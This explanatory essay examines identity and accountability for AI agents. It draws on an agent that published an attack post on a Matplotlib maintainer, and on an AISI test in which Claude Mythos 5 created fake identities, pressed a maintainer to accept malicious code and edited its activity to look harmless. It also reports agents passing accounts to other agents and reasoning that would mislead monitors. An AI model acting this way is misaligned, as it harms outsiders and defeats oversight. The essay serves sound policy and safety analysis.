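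In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, called itself MJ Rathbun and used the account crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub. Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's maintainers, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh, as the software developer Simon Willison described on his own blog (Willison, 2026).

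In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh investigated an agent that had published a 1,100-word attack on him. Because the agent had its own GitHub account, he could download its public activity and see that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. But the account didn't show who ran the agent, and he called it "untraceable".

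The operator then came forward anonymously and called the agent a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. According to the operator's statement on The Shamblog, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

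The operator did little to supervise the agent. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

Outsiders can't check that denial. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target, but he gives reasons for them, including how fast the posts appeared and how much their style differed from the operator's own writing.

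The operator sensibly kept the agent away from personal accounts, but this left Shambaugh with nobody to contact and made the operator's denial impossible to test. If the agent had used the operator's own GitHub login, the operator would have had a strong reason to read the post, though readers might have blamed the operator for the agent's words.

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and for platforms to enforce those rules. He didn't conclude that agents should have no identities. He complained that this agent's identity couldn't be traced to anyone, which is the problem identity binding is meant to solve. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to preserve the account as a public record, and the account then became inactive.

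### Fake accounts in a test by the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

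In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had run that model 43 times:

9 ÷ 43 = 21%

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

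Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or specifically told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led it to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. That doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents in other runs went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

One agent also posted public messages explaining to other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used the accounts. GitHub's log of those accounts would therefore not show which agent was acting at any moment, even though each account had a single name.

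The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI learned of it on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through the Tor network. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. They didn't need access to the fake accounts to do this because they controlled the machines.

### What happened when researchers replayed the incident

For the October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. This time the model had no internet access, and another program simulated the results of its actions. Agents on long tasks rely on a written summary of their earlier work, so the researchers edited that summary to change the information the model had.

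The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When they asked it separately, the model mostly said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

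The researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges. Creating a fake identity was one of the stages they looked for, and trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider was the last.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
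| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column makes some of the low numbers less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but mainly because it ran into or expected practical obstacles, so it might do worse where those obstacles were lower. In one Mythos 5 run, the obstacles were a blocked route to an email account and a CAPTCHA on GitHub's sign-up page. Ordinary sign-up defences can therefore stop an agent that has decided to create an account under a made-up identity.

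The 60% and 21% figures measure different things, so they don't show that Mythos 5 got worse. The simulated scenarios all started after several failed attempts to solve the challenge, which may make a model more likely to use forbidden methods. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its simulated runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may behave differently on the real internet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already found this model creating fake identities, so the problem doesn't seem limited to one company.

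Newer Anthropic models did much better, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training rather than from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

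### Accounts an operator issues and accounts an agent gets for itself

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of identity. Cossa wants organisations to issue identities to their agents, while Mythos 5 created fake identities without anyone's permission. An operator can consistently favour issued identities and forbid unauthorised ones. The matplotlib case doesn't fit either category well.

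| | The purchasing agent | MJ Rathbun | Mythos 5's fake identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set up the accounts? | The furniture firm | Apparently the operator | The agent |
| Do they lead to the operator? | Yes, they carry the firm's name | No | No |
| Who can shut them? | The firm or the supplier | The operator or GitHub | GitHub, or whoever has the passwords |
| Who can stop the agent itself? | The firm | The operator, who let it run for six more days | AISI, which did so within about an hour of finding out |

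MJ Rathbun seems to have used accounts that its operator provided, and Shambaugh still couldn't find anyone responsible. AISI's agents used accounts that nobody had issued, but their operator was a public body that stopped them, reported the incident and worked with GitHub to clean up. Giving an agent an identity therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can be held accountable for it, and agents can invent identities even when their operator is accountable.

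The categories also overlap. An agent can use an issued mailbox to open accounts that nobody approved, and an impostor can take over an issued account, as happened to one agent in *Agents of Chaos*. Asking who created an account is therefore not enough. An injured party should also be able to find the operator, and the operator should be able to close the account without the agent's help.

### Whether registration would reach the agents that matter

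Supporters of IDs have to show that the agents most likely to cause harm would carry them. Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede that their design depends on the companies that run AI systems, and that they have not worked out a method for people who run their own agents. The agent MJ Rathbun comes close to this case because its operator ran it on a private virtual machine and split its work among several AI companies.

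Services could put pressure on such operators by refusing a phone number or a large payment to any agent without an ID. But an agent that passes as a human doesn't need one. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest asking for an ID from any visitor that fails a CAPTCHA-style test, though they expect such tests to weaken as AI improves.

Registering the right agent doesn't ensure that anyone notices what it does. AISI knew about all its runs, but nobody noticed the unauthorised activity for up to three days. The list of runs became useful once staff knew about the activity, because they could check all 122 and find the other nine with the same kind of behaviour.

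A few large services could settle much of this question by taking a random sample of confirmed abuse by agents and tracing as many of the operators as they can. Registration would reach most of these operators if they are mainly careless businesses, but if most are anonymous people or criminals, it would mainly burden operators like the furniture firm. Incidents in the news can't replace this sample, because reporters choose unusual ones.

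### Whether knowing which agent acted explains why

Shambaugh knew from the start which account had attacked him, but not why. The best clue came later, when the operator published the agent's "soul" document, a file that sets its personality. It included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator didn't know when those lines had been added. The account's name couldn't show whether a person or the agent wrote them, though a dated history of the file might have.

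The AISI case shows that even much better records may not settle the question. The researchers studied the full transcript and the model's written reasoning with Anthropic for nearly three months. They concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting poor arguments that allowed it to continue. For example, it took a settings file for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such tools too. Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence for the cause relatively indirect, since they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

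Reasoning of this kind also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads an agent's explanation may accept it. The report says Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified.

An investigator can use an agent's ID to find out whose records to request. Researchers could measure how much this helps by staging incidents with known causes, such as a misleading email or a changed instruction. They could give some investigators only the agent's ID, others the ID and an action log, and others the complete records, then count how often each group finds the cause. If investigators rarely find it with the ID alone, a law that requires IDs should also require operators to keep logs.

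### Who controls recovery

The furniture firm keeps control of its agent's accounts because password resets go to an address that only people can read. If an agent registers an account to an inbox it opened itself, the operator may have to ask the website for help, and may first have to prove that the account is its agent's.

An account that an agent leaves behind keeps working after the operator shuts the agent down, and in the AISI case later agents were able to pick up such accounts. In the MJ Rathbun case, by contrast, the operator could still post to the agent's blog and presumably could have removed the attack at any time, but such control helps other people only if the person who has it is willing to use it.

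This disagreement is the easiest to settle for any one operator. Someone can pick an agent's account at random, switch off the agent, and check whether an employee can log in and close the account. A company with many agents could publish the share of accounts that pass. If nearly all do, critics have less reason to worry that the company is losing control of its agents' accounts.

### Whether an agent can get accounts that nobody issued

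The July incident proves that an agent can do this on at least one large website. It is much less clear how often an agent would succeed elsewhere. CAPTCHAs stopped Mythos 5 in some simulated runs, and in the email to Schneier, the supposed agent Tenner reported similar trouble on real sites. But a code for verifying a fake US account costs about 26 cents, and an agent with a wallet might be able to buy one.

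Refusing to issue agents any identity wouldn't prevent this, because an agent with open internet access can look for accounts by itself. Refusing might even make it more likely, since an agent that needs an account to finish its task may try to create one. Nobody seems to have tested that. Researchers could give the same tasks to agents with and without an issued account, in a sealed copy of the web, and compare how often they invent fake identities.

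Websites could also invite testers to see which models get past their sign-up pages. They would need to repeat the tests with each new generation, because models may be getting better at overcoming obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may be part of the reason attack rates in AISI's simulations rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra.

AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring tests while they run and reviewed how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). None of these remedies relied on identities. The furniture firm can copy the first cheaply by letting the agent's server connect only to the firm's suppliers, its mail server and the few other services the agent needs. The agent then can't reach GitHub's sign-up page, even if it tries.

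### The privacy cost of tying every agent to a person

A rule that every agent must have a named owner would have helped Shambaugh, but it would also apply to people whose agents harm no one. Suppose a registry lists the owners of a million agents, and 100 serious complaints a year require an owner's name. The registry then stores

1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 names

for every one that it needs to reveal in a year. These numbers are invented, but harmless owners would almost certainly outnumber the others by a wide margin, and one break-in could expose them all.

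Chan and colleagues describe several other dangers in their 2024 paper. A government could force AI companies to reveal who uses a particular agent. Companies could track people through their agents' IDs, as Flanagan also warned. Services might also rank users by their agents' records and unfairly refuse some of them.

Businesses give up less privacy, because the purchasing agent's public identity can show the furniture firm's name while the office manager's name stays in the firm's register. Sole traders and private individuals have no company name to use in place of their own.

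Chan and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that an agent could be bound to a person without publishing the person's name. The link could show only that some real person is responsible, or a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action. Banks and phone companies are obvious candidates for the intermediary because they already know their customers. Licence plates work this way in most places, since other drivers can see the number but can't look up the owner.

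Shambaugh used a weaker method that needs no registry. He asked whoever ran MJ Rathbun to send him a secret key and post it from one of the agent's accounts. This would let the operator prove control of the account without giving a name. But proof of control doesn't give an injured person anyone to sue. Shambaugh later found clues to the operator's location and chose not to publish them because he didn't want to start a "witch hunt". That risk is a reason to give operators' names to a court or regulator rather than to the public.

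An intermediary can't fully remove the conflict between privacy and tracing. The thirty suppliers could recognise the faulty purchasing agent only because it showed them all the same ID, which would also let them track it. If the agent shows each supplier a different code, the suppliers can't tell that their complaints are about the same agent, and someone who knows which codes belong together has to connect the complaints. The intermediary could do this after, say, three suppliers complain. The agent would bother a few more suppliers before anyone stopped it, which seems acceptable for spam. If an agent is emptying bank accounts, the intermediary should act on the first complaint.
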